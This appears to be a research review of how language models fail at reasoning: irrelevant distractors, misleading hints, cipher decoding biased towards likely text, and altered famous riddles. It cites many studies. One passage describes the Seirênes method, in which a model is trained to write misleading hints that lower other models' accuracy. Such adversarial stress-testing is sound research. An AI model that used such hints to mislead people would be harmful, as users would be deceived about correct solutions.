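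*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured *attention* in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it worked on the same questions. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. The model gave much more attention to the distracting text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the account from the chains of thought but adds little to it, since a model has to attend to the cat's weight to write about it.

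Distractors substantially lowered accuracy only when they looked like a way of solving the problem. In tests by Gema and colleagues, snippets of Python code lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80%, while philosophical musings or remarks about cognitive biases never lowered accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

### False hints

Studies often report both irrelevant remarks and false hints as "distraction", but the two test different things. To ignore a remark about cats, a model only has to recognise that it doesn't matter. A false hint gives the model a reason to believe something untrue about the solution, so the model has to find the mistake in the hint to reject it. The suggested number in the cat study is closer to a false hint, and it harmed R1 more than any other addition.

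*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to resist more elaborate false hints. One model both writes the hints and solves the problems. It first tries a maths problem eight times without help, then writes two misleading hints and tries the problem eight more times with each. The reward for a hint is the share of correct answers without it minus the share with it. If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts alone and in three of eight with the hint, the reward for the hint is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. The model is also rewarded for correct answers, with and without the hints, so it learns to write misleading hints and to resist them at the same time.

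The training made the models better at mathematics in general. On seven sets of problems without hints, the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 52.1% after a standard form of reinforcement learning with the same computing budget.

Hints written by this small model also misled much stronger ones. Across seven sets of problems, six of which were also used in the test without hints, the hints raised the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 60.4% to 64.3% and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 21.6% to 26.8%. Gemini's error rate rose most on a set of olympiad-level problems, from 32.8% to 45.7%. Without hints, GPT-5.1 solved only 43.3% of the problems from a 2026 competition, while Gemini solved 93.3%, so GPT-5.1 was probably running with little or no reasoning. Its result may not apply when reasoning is turned on.

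These hints were relevant to the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that they typically began with a correct step and then introduced a fallacy, such as a false claim that a figure is symmetrical. A student might well follow such a hint from a teacher, so errors of this kind aren't clearly inhuman.

### Whether using every number is a mistake

Shi and colleagues point out that exam problems usually contain only the facts needed to solve them. A pupil who reads about five small kiwis can therefore reasonably suspect that the five matters, and the inference is even more reasonable for a model trained on thousands of such exercises. Gema and colleagues also say that trying to use everything in the prompt may be desirable behaviour. On this view, treating the extra fact as relevant is a sensible guess about what the problem's writer intended.

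This is a good defence of the answer to the sourdough question but a weaker defence of the answer of 185 kiwis, because small kiwis still count towards the total. The convention is a reason to look for a use for the five small kiwis, but it doesn't make subtracting them correct.

Shi and colleagues also told the model that it could ignore irrelevant information. If the errors came only from assuming that every number matters, this should have removed most of them. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the 22.6 points lost when the irrelevant sentences were added. This suggests that the assumption explains only part of the failure, although a model from 2022 may simply have been bad at following the instruction.

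Irrelevant information can mislead people too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies, going back to 1979, in which it significantly lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults. Those studies used different problems, so they don't show whether people would err less often than models on these ones. Rajeev and colleagues say people ignore additions like the cat sentence, but tested only models. The question about the cat and the dog is the clearest candidate for an inhuman failure, because it is hard to imagine many adults getting it wrong, however long they thought about it.

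### A reduced failure

Recent models show less of this failure. When Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the hardest kinds of distractor from the 2023 test, all three kept high accuracy, and longer reasoning did not reduce it. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that semantically related but irrelevant sentences in school arithmetic problems lowered the accuracy of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model by only about 3%, even before the special training.

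As with earlier models, the remaining errors are more likely when the irrelevant sentence is related to the problem. In 2023, sentences on the problem's topic caused more errors than unrelated ones, and in 2025 irrelevant mathematics misled models that ignored irrelevant philosophy. *DAGGER* (2026), which tests models on word problems in Bangla, uses only distractors that fit the story, on the grounds that a model can filter out an unrelated sentence by its surface features. There is little evidence on the strongest recent models. The newest large model in these studies is Gemini 3 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues tested on false hints.

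Targeted training helps, at least with smaller models. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, training on problems with superfluous numbers raised accuracy on new ones by about 8%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors also helped on problems unlike those in the training set. But resistance to one kind of distraction doesn't always carry over to another. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 against false hints, distractors in multiple-choice questions did less harm, but irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems still caused a loss of 3.05%, compared with 2.96% before.

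## Doing worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words

On some mechanical tasks, such as decoding a simple cipher, language models make more mistakes when the correct answer is odd or meaningless text than when it is an ordinary sentence, even though the steps are the same. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this failure from how developers train the models, then found it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) An early reasoning model made fewer of these errors, but they followed the same pattern. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a model from 2025 or 2026.

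### Decoding "stay" and "staz"

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to a after z. People on internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, or "rot-13". To decode a message, number the alphabet from 1 to 26, subtract 13 from the number of each coded letter, and add 26 if the result is below 1. These are the calculations for two short messages, "fgnl" and "fgnm":

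| Coded letter | f | g | n | l | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its number | 6 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| After the shift | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Decoded letter | s | t | a | y | z |

The first message is "stay" and the second is "staz", which isn't a word. Each takes four subtractions, and the procedure doesn't depend on whether the result is a word.

### The argument from training

To decode a message *x*, a language model has to find the text *y* with the highest probability given *x*, written *P*(*y* | *x*). By Bayes' rule, this is also the *y* with the highest *P*(*x* | *y*) × *P*(*y*). Here *P*(*x* | *y*) is the probability that *y* would produce the coded message *x*, and *P*(*y*) is the probability of *y* as a piece of text, whatever the coded message is.

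If a model's estimates of the cipher were exact, the second factor would make no difference. "Staz" produces "fgnm" with probability 1 and "stay" produces it with probability 0, so "stay" would score zero however common it is. But a model learns from examples, and its estimates are never exact. Suppose it puts these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.01, and "stay" is 1,000 times as common in text as "staz". Then "staz" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, "stay" scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the model outputs "stay".

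The bias matters less as the model gets better at the cipher. If the estimate for "stay" fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, "stay" would score only 0.1 and the right answer would score higher. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that unlikely answers are harder for models, not impossible. They don't claim that a model actually does this multiplication. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the approach as computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system has to solve and doesn't specify how the system solves it.

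The argument also implies that models will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. Training data contains few examples of a rare task, so a model's estimates of *P*(*x* | *y*) should be less accurate.

### The first results

McCoy and colleagues tested the first prediction with three sets of sentences. The likely ones came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second set, they replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length. For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, which produced "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 answered without a chain of thought, and its accuracy on the first and third sets was as follows:

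| Task | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Moving misplaced articles | 83% | 2% |

(Pig Latin turns "frogs" into "ogsfray". In the last task, the model has to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The input there is nearly the same text as the answer, so it is harder to tell which of the two causes the errors.)

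The wrong answers were often the ones the theory predicts. In one experiment, the researchers took likely sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one. In one of the altered sentences, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both models gave the likely sentence more often than the correct one. When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message, much as models give the famous answer to an altered riddle. For example, with a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

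The second prediction also held. GPT-4 decoded 82% of likely sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% of those encoded with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used and many tutorials copy. With a shift of 2, it decoded only 2%. It also sorted words into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order (80% against 32%). GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often, so the gap for words doesn't seem to arise because sorting backwards is harder in itself.

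*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, which come from other companies. Across five tasks and five models, the probability of the answer had a significant effect on accuracy in all but two cases. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it scored 0% whether the answer was likely or unlikely.

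### Right letters, wrong word

Writing out the steps makes each letter a small task of its own, which might remove the problem. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested this by having GPT-4 decode single words one letter per line and then write the whole word. All the answers were seven letters and two tokens long. Some were common words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

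The results below are for 100 words of each kind at two of the shifts. A chain counts as correct if all seven of its letters are right.

| Shift and type of answer | Correct chains | Correct final answers | Correct chains, wrong answer | Wrong chains, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
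| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

GPT-4 wrote correct chains almost as often for nonsense as for common words. Most of the difference arose afterwards, when it put the letters together. Having written S, T, A and Z, a model may answer "STAY", because that is a word. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 spoiled 14 of its 21 correct chains for nonsense answers and 7 of its 26 for common words. The same habit helped when the answer really was a word, since it rescued 34 of 74 faulty chains. (The counts don't show how faulty those chains were, and a chain with one wrong letter is easier to rescue than one with five.)

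The rescues at a shift of 13 probably had a second cause. Rot-13 is so common online that GPT-4 may have decoded some words without relying on what it had just written. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest this as the reason GPT-4 corrected more chains at 13 than at 4.

But GPT-4 did more than guess likely words. Its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew towards 12 and rose again towards 25, apart from a spike at 13. A system that counts through the alphabet unreliably would show this pattern, because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

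### The test of o1-preview

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on the same kinds of tasks. Unlike GPT-4, o1-preview had reasoning training, which could plausibly have removed the bias.

On all four tasks in the table of GPT-4's results, o1-preview still did better when the answer was likely. On the cipher, it was right 92% of the time for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. GPT-4 scored far lower, at 51% and 13%, but its gap was 38 percentage points, compared with 45 for o1-preview. The largest improvements were on other tasks, and o1-preview did particularly well at moving articles. GPT-4 had answered directly, without a chain of thought, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the chain of thought.

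o1-preview tended to use more reasoning tokens on all four tasks when the answer was unlikely, but it still got more of these items wrong. OpenAI hid the model's chains of thought but reported their length.

The results for common and rare tasks looked much better at first. The researchers used five pairs of tasks:

- decoding a shift of 13 or of 12
- translating into Pig Latin or into an invented version with a different ending
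- forming an acronym from the first or the second letters of words
- converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)*x* + 32, or computing (7/5)*x* + 31
- sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order

Earlier models did much better on the common version of at least some pairs, while o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of every pair. But on several tasks o1-preview got nearly everything right, so a difference could not show.

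The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, so that sorting depended on the later letters, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. With the ciphers, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the sentence was less likely.

o1-preview sometimes used more tokens on a rare task than on a common one, even when it was about as accurate on both. It formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms correctly, but used far more tokens on the second kind. It also used far more tokens for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13. In the other three pairs of tasks, token use was almost the same.

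McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the bias could enter a reasoning model. First, a system that has learned to predict text tends to produce probable text, even in the steps of its own reasoning, as Prabhakar and colleagues had already found in GPT-4. Second, if a model compares several lines of reasoning and selects the one with the most plausible result, it will tend to reject a correct chain that ends in "staz".

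The second explanation fits the longer chains of thought, since a model that assumes a nonsensical answer is a mistake has a reason to start again. Starting again is often sensible, because most coded messages do mean something. But nobody outside OpenAI could read o1-preview's reasoning, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could do so by repeating the test with an open reasoning model and checking whether the correct letters appear in the chain of thought and where the model abandons them.

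### Why broken ciphers don't settle it

Current models are very good at breaking real ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that people using AI have solved dozens of historical ones. Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

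In these cases the message is ordinary language and the key is unknown, so a preference for likely text helps. Suppose someone intercepts "fgnl" and knows only that it is a shift cipher. Only one of the 25 possible shifts gives an English word, "stay", so that is almost certainly the message. For "fgnm", the only English word is "tuba", at a shift of 12. A good codebreaker would answer "tuba", and if the sender had written "staz", nobody could tell from the code alone. In the embers experiments, by contrast, the model already has the key and only has to apply it.

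A model can also leave the decoding to a program. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how the model read a message from Enigma, a German cipher machine. It guessed that the text contained the place name "ROSENOW" written twice, wrote software to simulate the machine, and searched for a key that fitted. The guess relied on what text was likely, but the software applied the cipher regardless of how likely the output was. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists five conditions that make a historical problem suitable for AI, including that custom code can help to solve it and that someone can clearly prove or disprove the solution. Ciphers with readable messages meet both conditions.

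### Evidence from newer models

The closest recent result is in *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested many models on words from Prabhakar and colleagues' collection at all 25 shifts. With a simple request to reason step by step, accuracy in Meta's Llama 3.1 family rose with scale, from 0.8% with 8 billion weights to 30.4% with 70 billion and 44.2% with 405 billion. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 93.6% at low effort and 98.4% at high effort.

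The test had 25 words per shift, or 625 words, so 98.4% means 10 errors. Even if all ten fell on the 22 uncommon shifts, the error rate on those would be only 1.8%, so the difference between common and uncommon shifts had almost disappeared for this model. But Chen and colleagues used only the most probable group of words, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles nonsense.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to move each letter in a meaningless string one place forward, without running code. The models were nearly perfect on short strings, so they could produce unlikely text when the task was easy. Accuracy collapsed at some longer length, typically between 10 and 100 letters. The shuffled sentence about dogs and a jungle, at 35 letters, is within that range. Accuracy fell much faster than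 *e*<sup>−β*N*</sup>, the gradual decline expected for a string of *N* letters if each letter had the same small, independent error rate β. However, the researchers did not test ordinary sentences of the same length, so the collapse may have nothing to do with how likely the answer was.

Small recent models still have preferences that the evidence doesn't justify. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model favoured some over others. The theory requires this kind of built-in expectation, but the experiment did not measure whether it causes decoding errors.

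o1-preview was more accurate than earlier models, but it still did worse when the right answer was an unlikely string of words. This gap may have shrunk in newer models on short messages, because a model that can carry out a procedure almost perfectly should rarely fall back on likely wording. McCoy and colleagues put their sentences online, so this would be easy to test by running them on a current model with its code tools turned off, and adding longer messages if the scores came out close to 100%.

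### Whether people do the same

People also find likely text easier to read, so the effect might not be inhuman. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the probability of text to be sensitive to that probability, and human readers also have expectations about which text is likely.

But ease of reading is a poor explanation for the cipher results. In decoding, the model always reads gibberish, and only the likelihood of what it has to write varies. In the reverse test, encoding English sentences in rot-13, the model read likely or unlikely text and always wrote gibberish. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 21% on likely sentences to 11% on unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect. Reading may therefore account for part of GPT-4's trouble, but the drop in decoding was larger, from 51% to 13%.

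There is little human data to compare with this. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment with everyday scenarios, people's accuracy fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each standard deviation drop in the text's predictability. That effect is tiny, but understanding a scenario is very different from applying a cipher. There appear to be no published human scores for the ciphers.

A fair comparison would give people the same coded messages, a printed alphabet, a pencil and as much time as they wanted. If they took longer over "staz" but got it right as often as "stay", unlikely text would demand more effort from them without making them less accurate, whereas o1-preview spent more effort and was still less accurate. If their accuracy fell as steeply as the models' did, the failure would not be inhuman. The comparison would also need to record each letter people write down, because GPT-4 made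 its oddest errors after it had finished decoding. A person who has correctly written S, T, A and Z on four lines may well suspect a mistake and check, but would probably not then write "STAY" two times out of three.

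## Answering the famous riddle instead of the altered one

When asked how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday, a language model may answer that his horse is named Friday. That is the answer to the original riddle, in which he leaves on Friday.

Leading models from early 2026 got about half of altered versions of famous riddles wrong when they answered quickly, and they tended to do worse when they knew the original riddle well. Longer reasoning was associated with fewer of these errors in some tests and more in others.

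### Nine models and 100 people

Fascendini and colleagues gave each model 60 riddles, 30 genuine and 30 altered, ten times each. Results differed widely between models, which the averages reported earlier don't show. The last column of this table gives the share of the genuine riddles that each model could recite almost word for word when given the opening.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Recited |
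|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

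Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten points and was the only model to beat people on the altered riddles. But bigger or newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the genuine riddles and worst on the altered ones, where the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it by more than 20 points. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1.

Looking for a trick, such as wordplay or an unusual meaning, caused 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to the altered riddles. People looked for a trick in 11.6% of their answers to the altered riddles.

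The models reportedly ran without extended reasoning, but Fascendini and colleagues turned it off manually only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's default included some hidden reasoning, that could explain part of its lead.

### Memorised riddles

To find out which riddles the nine models knew, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. All nine could complete the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo), but there were others that no model could complete.

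The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. A 50% chance of being right would rise to about 59% on the genuine riddle and fall to about 43% on the altered one.

This is only a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. Memorizing a riddle also isn't enough to cause the mistake, since Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got most of the altered ones right.

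A better test of memory is to reword an altered puzzle while keeping its logic. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using well-known puzzles that they had made trivial. In the original version of one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

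In the original riddle, two chameleons of different colours both change to the third colour when they meet, and the chameleons can never all become the same colour. For all of them to be maroon, for example, the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons must both reach zero, so the difference between them must reach zero too. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, so none of them can reach zero. The altered version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival.

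Across 64 puzzles, all nine models in this comparison scored higher on the reworded version than on the altered one. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. The two versions had the same logic, so the famous wording probably caused some of the errors. But GPT-4o still got nearly half of the reworded puzzles wrong. It may have been bad at these easy questions, or it may have recognised the famous puzzles despite the new wording.

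A model can also be influenced by the original puzzle when it answers the altered one correctly. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used a version of the original's argument about remainders and never mentioned pairing the chameleons off. Malek and colleagues found leftovers from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and 76 of GPT-4o's.

These alterations made the puzzles easier, so added difficulty doesn't explain the failures. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 failed every altered version of one kind of trick maths question, but those alterations added a complication. The models might have failed even if they had never seen the originals.

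Models don't always answer from memory when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact. *MemoReason* (2026) changed the numbers and dates in factual documents, kept the familiar names, and asked four models questions that required reasoning about the changed text. The share of a model's wrong answers that repeated the real-world fact averaged only 2% to 3% per question, partly because questions the model never got wrong counted as zero. Still, the result suggests that models rely on memory much less here than with riddles, perhaps because a riddle's exact wording appears repeatedly in training data with the same answer.

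### People who have never heard the riddle

Few of the human participants seem to have known the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, which removed only 8 of 600 answers. This gave the participants an advantage, because someone who has never heard the riddle about a horse called Friday can't be misled by remembering it. The study therefore compares models that know many of the riddles with people who mostly don't, and this may explain part of the difference between them.

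People tend to overuse methods they have learned. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, which *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) describes as the negative effect of previous experience on solving new problems. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) attributes it partly to memory, since familiar strategies come to mind more easily.

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with problems about measuring water. People practised on problems solvable by filling jar B, then pouring off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. They then had to measure 20 units when jars A, B and C held 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but many people missed the simpler method of filling jar A and pouring off 3.

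Luchins's participants still solved such problems correctly, but slowly, whereas a model that gives the famous riddle's answer to an altered one is often wrong. A fairer comparison would be to teach people the 30 riddles and their answers, wait a few weeks, and then give them the altered versions. Some would surely give the old answers, but it is less clear that people would do so two times in three, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

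### Clever answers and misquoted riddles

Some altered riddles also have clever answers that work. In one that Fascendini and colleagues tested, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and Sunday could be the name of his horse. They had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found this too strict and added a permissive scoring that also accepts other valid answers, including the one about the horse.

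The 50.7% average already uses the permissive scoring, so valid but unexpected answers don't explain the models' errors. The odds of a right answer were about 11 times as high on genuine riddles as on altered ones under permissive scoring, and about 14 times as high under strict scoring. People's score on the altered riddles differed little between the two, at 80.5% under permissive scoring and 77.4% under strict.

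The question "How is that possible?" also makes a trick seem likely, since nobody normally asks it about a man who stays three days. Fascendini and colleagues accept that it may be statistically rational to look for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle, because riddles online nearly always have one. But the trick still has to fit the riddle. "Fire" is a good answer when the speaker lives if fed and dies if given water, but a bad one for the altered version, in which water makes the speaker thrive.

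A model may also assume that the user has misquoted the riddle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant randomly walks clockwise or anticlockwise along the edges. Only two of the eight equally likely combinations (all clockwise and all anticlockwise) avoid a collision, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

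One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This correction is defensible because the altered phrase barely makes sense, and stating it lets the user object. The other two models answered the usual puzzle without mentioning the change.

Correcting an altered riddle back to its familiar form is harder to defend when the changed detail is explicit. In an old riddle about a boy hurt in a car accident with his father, the surgeon says "he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, researchers studying medical ethics cases rewrote the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

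### Infertile rabbits

Longer reasoning gives a model more time to detect a change to a riddle, but also more time to dismiss the change as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, every pair of rabbits produces a new pair each month once it is old enough, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, changed "permanently" to "temporarily", and gave the Fibonacci answer.

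Jang and colleagues tested this on 80 altered puzzles derived from ten classics, with 16 attempts at each. For four models they could turn the thinking mode off and on:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so this compares short reasoning with long reasoning. Because each model was the same in both modes, the longer reasoning, not a difference in training, must have lowered the scores of the two Qwen models and Claude.

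Qwen3-32B often failed by recognizing an altered condition and later abandoning it, rather than by overlooking it. Another model checked the start of each response and found that Qwen had taken the conditions into account 96.3% of the time with thinking on and 84.2% with thinking off. Jang and colleagues call one common reason "input distrust", in which the model treats part of the question as a typo or a translation error. In one case, a reasoning model was told that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but it treated that sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

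They tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B, using altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal thinking | 29.6% | 72.8% |
| Thinking cut off at 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| Best of three hints | 42.7% | 75.7% |

Cutting the reasoning short improved performance on the altered problems but badly hurt it on the originals. Another approach was to add hints telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as given. The best hint helped with the altered problems without hurting performance on the originals, which suggests that some of the errors, but not all, came from the model treating the alterations as mistakes.

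These maths results are weaker evidence than the puzzle results, because some of the official answers are wrong. One sample problem from the wider set asks for the solutions of (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. For another, which asks for the smallest value of an expression, the official answer is 1/36, but 1/84 is possible. A third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. One language model drafted the problems, another wrote the solutions, and the human check evidently missed some errors. With mistakes like these in the answer key, careless answers can be marked correct, so the results may exaggerate the benefit of thinking less.

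### Reasoning models that did better

Reasoning models did better on other tests. On the full set of 97 trivial puzzles that Malek and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o got 19.6% right, o1 59.8% and o3 74.2%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a similar difference on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, where o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The gap between reasoning models and other models from the same company was smaller for Google (10.1 percentage points) and Anthropic (8.0).

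These comparisons are between different models, so the reasoning may not have caused the improvement, and they don't show that turning on a thinking mode will help a given model. The result also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's larger reasoning models were clearly better than GPT-4o at the altered puzzles, but its smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, did worse in the tests by Jang and colleagues, getting 29.5% right compared with GPT-4o's 48.4%.

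Models trained to reason still had this problem in 2025. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed one condition in simple, mostly primary-school problems in Chinese, which often lowered accuracy by more than 60%. Some of the altered problems had no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised this in fewer than 10% of them.

One possible cause is that models choose a method based on a problem's wording. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained to reason on other models' outputs. Some of these outputs went straight to the answer, while others checked and backtracked. The trained models chose between the two styles based on irrelevant words in the question rather than the problem's structure. Even starting the response with "Let" instead of "To" could change its length and accuracy. If a few incidental words can have this effect, the full text of a famous puzzle could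 easily trigger its usual solution.

Instructions can partly counteract the habit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read the problem twice, list what it states, solve it step by step and check the answer. They also banned memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't mention. The prompt raised the accuracy of five small open models on altered puzzles by 4.7 to 10.1 points. The best of them, a Qwen model, improved from 49.7% to only 56.4%.

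### Newer models

The 2026 tests with thinking turned on cover related problems. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short trick questions, including some like whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. The group of questions closest to altered riddles tests default assumptions, such as that a surgeon is a man. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 20 points on this group, but it has only five questions, so the gain is equivalent to one more correct answer.

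Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones on variations of simple problems, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between versions with the same structure and difficulty. Some errors on altered riddles may therefore come from a general sensitivity to small changes rather than from a remembered answer.

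The most recent models are good at genuine riddles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles written by people, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, solving 84% to 86% of each. But 163 of the puzzles date from 2020 or earlier, so the models may have seen many of them in training. A model can also score high on genuine riddles and low on altered ones, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

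For quick answers, this failure was close to persistent in early 2026, because neither larger nor newer models were reliably better. It was reduced in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made far fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still did worse on altered riddles than on genuine ones. The evidence on reasoning is too mixed to classify the failure the same way for all models. The cleanest comparisons, which test the same model with thinking off and on, come from 2025, and the models that did worst in them are now well out of date.

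## Missing an unstated requirement: the car wash question

Language models sometimes give practical advice that can't work because they overlook an unstated requirement. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

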